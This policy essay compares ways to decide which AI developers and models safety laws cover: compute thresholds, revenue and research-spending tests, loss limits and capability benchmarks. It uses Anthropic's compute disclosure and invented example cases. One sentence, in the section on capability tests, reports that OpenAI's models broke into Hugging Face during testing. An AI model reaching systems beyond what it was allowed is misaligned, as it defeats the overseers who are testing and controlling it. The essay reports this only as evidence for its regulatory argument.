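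The state has begun preparing for more testing. Newsom's order told agencies to implement two recent laws faster. One sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors. His successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

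### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, some considerably less. They included models that advanced the frontier of AI capability. He said outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic uses, and that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms. McCandlish was a lead author, with Jared Kaplan, of the 2020 study that made the case for scaling, so he is unlikely to underrate compute.

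McCandlish later confirmed that the totals include reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. A figure for pretraining alone would have left open whether the models crossed the threshold once post-training was counted.

Under SB 53, a Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model. Anthropic doesn't have to publish the law's transparency report when it releases such a model, and an incident involving the model can't be a frontier-model incident. Anthropic can still be a large frontier developer, because training a single model above the threshold is enough. The law may therefore cover Anthropic but not most of the models it sells.

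Before this disclosure, the best evidence that a 10^26 threshold misses dangerous models was a speculative estimate for GPT-5. McCandlish's statement is much firmer about compute, but he gave no totals for individual models. If the exceptions to "most" are Anthropic's most capable models, the threshold still covers those that matter most. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, guesses that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 and that several Opus models used less. To settle the question, Anthropic would have to name a model below the threshold that it considers dangerous enough to need special safeguards.

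Compute still matters a great deal. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. The two companies' accounts are compatible because compute is a better guide to the relative capability of one company's models than of models from different companies, just as brain size predicts intelligence better among primates than between primates and crows. A law that sets a single compute threshold for every company relies on the less reliable comparison between companies.

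The disclosure also poses a problem for plans to limit AI development by monitoring large data centres. backslashN cites Plan A, a proposal for an international agreement that would make advances in algorithms public, assuming that governments were monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. At the average speed of DeepSeek's H800 chips, performing 10^26 operations in three months takes about 38,000 chips, while 10^25 takes about 3,800, which a government or company could hide more easily. Nesov replies that the danger depends on how much compute the worst capabilities need. He guesses that the first version of Fable used 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods would cut this to about 10^26, so a secret project trying to match it would still be large.

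McCandlish expects AI to take over more of the research on algorithms, which could speed up progress even if training runs stop growing. If so, any compute threshold would lose its usefulness faster than the historical rates imply. He wants regulators to consider models' actual capabilities and the pace of AI-assisted research as well as the size of single training runs.

### Whether to lower the threshold to 10^25

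Anthropic had supported SB 53 and called the bill's 10^26 threshold a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish says this would probably affect Anthropic more than most companies, because the company believes its training is more efficient than its competitors', and he thinks that is reasonable.

A bill that Anthropic drafted and circulated in Congress also set its threshold at 10^25 operations. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, attacked it in October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports him adding on 30 November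 that leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Smaller developers would find the costs harder to absorb than rich companies would, so safety rules might end up protecting Anthropic from competition.

McCandlish's disclosure four days later weakens the case for a 10^27 threshold. Most of the year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, used less than a tenth of that. The largest estimate for any model discussed so far is 5 × 10^26, for Grok 4. Some unreleased models may well reach 10^27, but a law that used it to define the frontier would have excluded most of one leading company's models.

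Sacks's argument about cost is better supported. A training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $16 million, and one of 10^26 about $160 million, at the average speed of DeepSeek's chips and the rental price it assumed of $2 an hour per chip. These figures leave out salaries and failed experiments, but a start-up could pay for the smaller run with one good funding round. Kumar and Manning's forecast also supports his prediction that the number of models covered would keep growing.

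The rest of the law determines whether those start-ups would have to do anything. Anthropic's recommendation applies to large developers, and under California's $500 million revenue test, a start-up with few customers would avoid the heavier duties at either threshold. Sacks's objection is strong if a 10^25 threshold alone triggers expensive duties, but fairly weak if the law also includes a good test of company size. A company's revenue can also exceed a fixed limit while its models remain ordinary, which may be part of what he means by "eventually".

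The lower threshold is already rather high for its purpose, a problem Sacks doesn't raise. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, better algorithms had cancelled out a tenfold reduction in the threshold by early 2026. Kimi K2.5 would still fall below the new threshold.

### Choosing developers instead of models

A law could instead cover certain companies and apply to everything they build. In the 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this approach and suggested spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger.

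The idea avoids several problems with counting operations. A company's duties don't change when it trains more efficiently, moves work from pretraining to reinforcement learning, or distils a large model into a small one. Research spending also includes the experiments that compute rules leave out. A regulator knows who the company is before training begins, so duties can apply to models under test. A rule for large developers would have covered OpenAI in July 2026 whatever the size of the two models, provided the law also required companies to report that kind of incident.

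Revenue is easy to check in audited accounts, but a revenue test misses a well-funded start-up that hasn't sold anything yet. A research-spending test catches such a company sooner, but accountants have to decide what counts as AI research, and a conglomerate can spread the work across subsidiaries. Either test needs to cover only companies that develop general-purpose models. Otherwise a supermarket chain that trains a small program to forecast demand would qualify on revenue.

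One proposed California ballot measure tries to avoid relying on a single number. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* lists six characteristics of a covered company:

| Characteristic | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Market valuation, with AI a substantial part of the business | $10 billion |
| Capital raised for AI development | $1 billion |
| Yearly spending on AI research and development | $500 million |
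| Yearly revenue from AI products | $500 million |
| Training compute | 10^26 operations, or a figure set by a commission |
| Employees working on AI | 500 |

It also has a separate requirement about the capability of the company's models. The capital and valuation tests would cover a rich start-up that has no revenue yet.

Another approach is to rank the companies. In December 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and State Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill aimed at the five fastest-moving AI labs, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*. The bill would limit the share of computing power these labs can devote to recursive self-improvement and require independent checks of their monthly safety reports. The state's emergency services office would adjust the limits each quarter. A ranking doesn't go out of date the way a fixed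 number does, and five companies are few enough to supervise. But the sixth company would have no duties under the bill, however dangerous its models are, and the five would have an incentive to dispute what "fastest-moving" means.

All these rules can miss capable models from small or little-known developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also notes that the California and New York laws impose obligations only on developers, while SB 1047 would have imposed some on companies that supply compute. When someone modifies an open-weight model on rented chips, the company that rents out the chips may be the only large business involved.

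The choice of companies is still open even under the existing law. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list it among the early design decisions that will shape how California manages risk for years, in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how the state should carry out SB 53. They also want California to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### Regulating without a training threshold

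Some researchers would do without a training threshold. In August, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published several tentative proposals for slowing the most advanced AI development in the United States. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) would let the government require companies to spend, for example, at least 70 percent of their compute on serving outside customers and 25 percent on safety research whose code and results they publish. That would leave 5 percent for everything else, including training stronger models. Auditors inside the companies would check these shares.

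This rule governs how companies divide their compute, so a more efficient training method doesn't exempt a model. But such a method does let a company make faster progress with its remaining 5 percent of compute, so Lifland and colleagues would have the government track progress with a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index and change the required shares if models improved too quickly. The measure would include some private benchmarks to make cheating harder.

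They also suggest letting companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Age is an even cruder proxy for capability than compute, but better algorithms can't reduce it, and an auditor can check it against training records. They would prefer to limit risk directly, with outside assessors judging whether a company stayed below a set probability of catastrophe each month. They admit that this would be hard to do well, and that because risk assessment is subjective, the system would be vulnerable to an incompetent or ill-intentioned government.

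These proposals are mainly about what leading companies may do, so they still need a rule for deciding which companies count as leading. They are less suited to finding an unknown developer with a dangerous model.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using loss, a measure that lies between compute and capability tests. In November he published the trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss and proposed that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. Companies would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit.

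Loss improves when a developer finds better algorithms or data, so it would capture much of the progress that raw compute misses. A developer can also measure it during pretraining, before the model has learned to act as an agent. But loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which has recently produced some of the largest gains in programming and cyber skill. Companies would also need to measure it on the same hidden text, since a model predicts some kinds of writing better than others and a developer could train on a text it knew in advance.

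Tests of finished models capture those later gains, but they come late. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, so any duties that depended on the test results might not have applied yet.

### Three cases

Most of the existing laws already combine tests, and how they do so matters as much as the numbers. California, New York and Illinois impose their full duties only if a company exceeds both the compute and revenue thresholds. Europe effectively requires only one test, because a model faces the strictest rules if it exceeds 10^25 FLOP or if the Commission designates it on other evidence.

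Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two tests misses 20 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones, and that their errors are unrelated. Selecting only the models that both tests flag cuts false alarms to 1 percent but raises misses to 36 percent. Selecting the models that either test flags cuts misses to 4 percent but raises false alarms to 19 percent. The second rule is usually better for a law that uses the tests only to decide which models deserve a closer look. Real errors overlap, so the improvement would be smaller. For instance, a small, efficient developer is likely to fall below both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold.

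The invented cases below show how the main triggers would work. The open-weight model's compute and capability are close to those of Kimi K2.5, and the capability scores are on the public scale of Epoch AI's index.

| | Large developer | Start-up | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Revenue last year | $8 billion | $40 million | $200 million |
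| Yearly AI research spending | $5 billion | $150 million | $400 million |
| General capability score | 155 | 138 | 148 |
| Can build working cyberattacks | Yes | No | Yes |

A good filter would select the large developer's efficient model and the open-weight model for testing, and leave the start-up alone.

| Trigger | Large developer | Start-up | Open-weight release | Known before training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
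| Compute above 10^26 | Miss | Correct | Miss | Yes |
| Compute above 10^25 | Correct | False alarm | Miss | Yes |
| Compute above 10^25 and revenue above $500 million | Correct | Correct | Miss | Yes |
| Research spending above $500 million | Correct | Correct | Miss | Yes |
| Capability score above 145 | Correct | Correct | Correct | No |
| Research spending above $500 million, or score above 145 | Correct | Correct | Correct | For the large developer only |

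The current American threshold misses both dangerous models. Lowering it to 10^25 catches the large developer's model but also produces the false alarm Sacks predicted. Combining the lower threshold with a revenue test, which is close to what Anthropic recommends, removes the false alarm. A test of research spending gives the same results in these cases, and it would still catch the large developer's model if the developer cut its training compute tenfold, to 6 × 10^24, which is below the lower threshold.

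The start-up is easy to classify here because it is both small and harmless. If it had raised $2 billion, spent $700 million a year on research and trained a model that scored 150, it would deserve scrutiny despite its low revenue. The test combining compute and revenue would not cover it, but the spending test and the capability test each would.

Only the capability score identifies the open-weight model, and it may do so too late. A regulator who waits until the developer has published the parameters can still warn companies to fix their software, but can't stop people from using the model. For the score to be more useful, the law would have to require developers to run the benchmarks before release, including developers with no other duties. Running benchmarks is much cheaper than testing for dangerous capabilities, but a foreign developer with no business in the country might ignore the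 requirement.

The last trigger in the table applies when a developer meets either of the two kinds of test. A large developer would have duties from the start, covering security, internal testing and incidents during training. Other developers would have none until a finished model scored above 145, when they would have to test it for dangerous abilities before release. A legislator could add compute above 10^26 as a third way to qualify, which would cover a company that was about to train a very large model but hadn't yet spent much on research. This would add few false alarms, because anyone who can pay for a run of that size can usually afford the tests.
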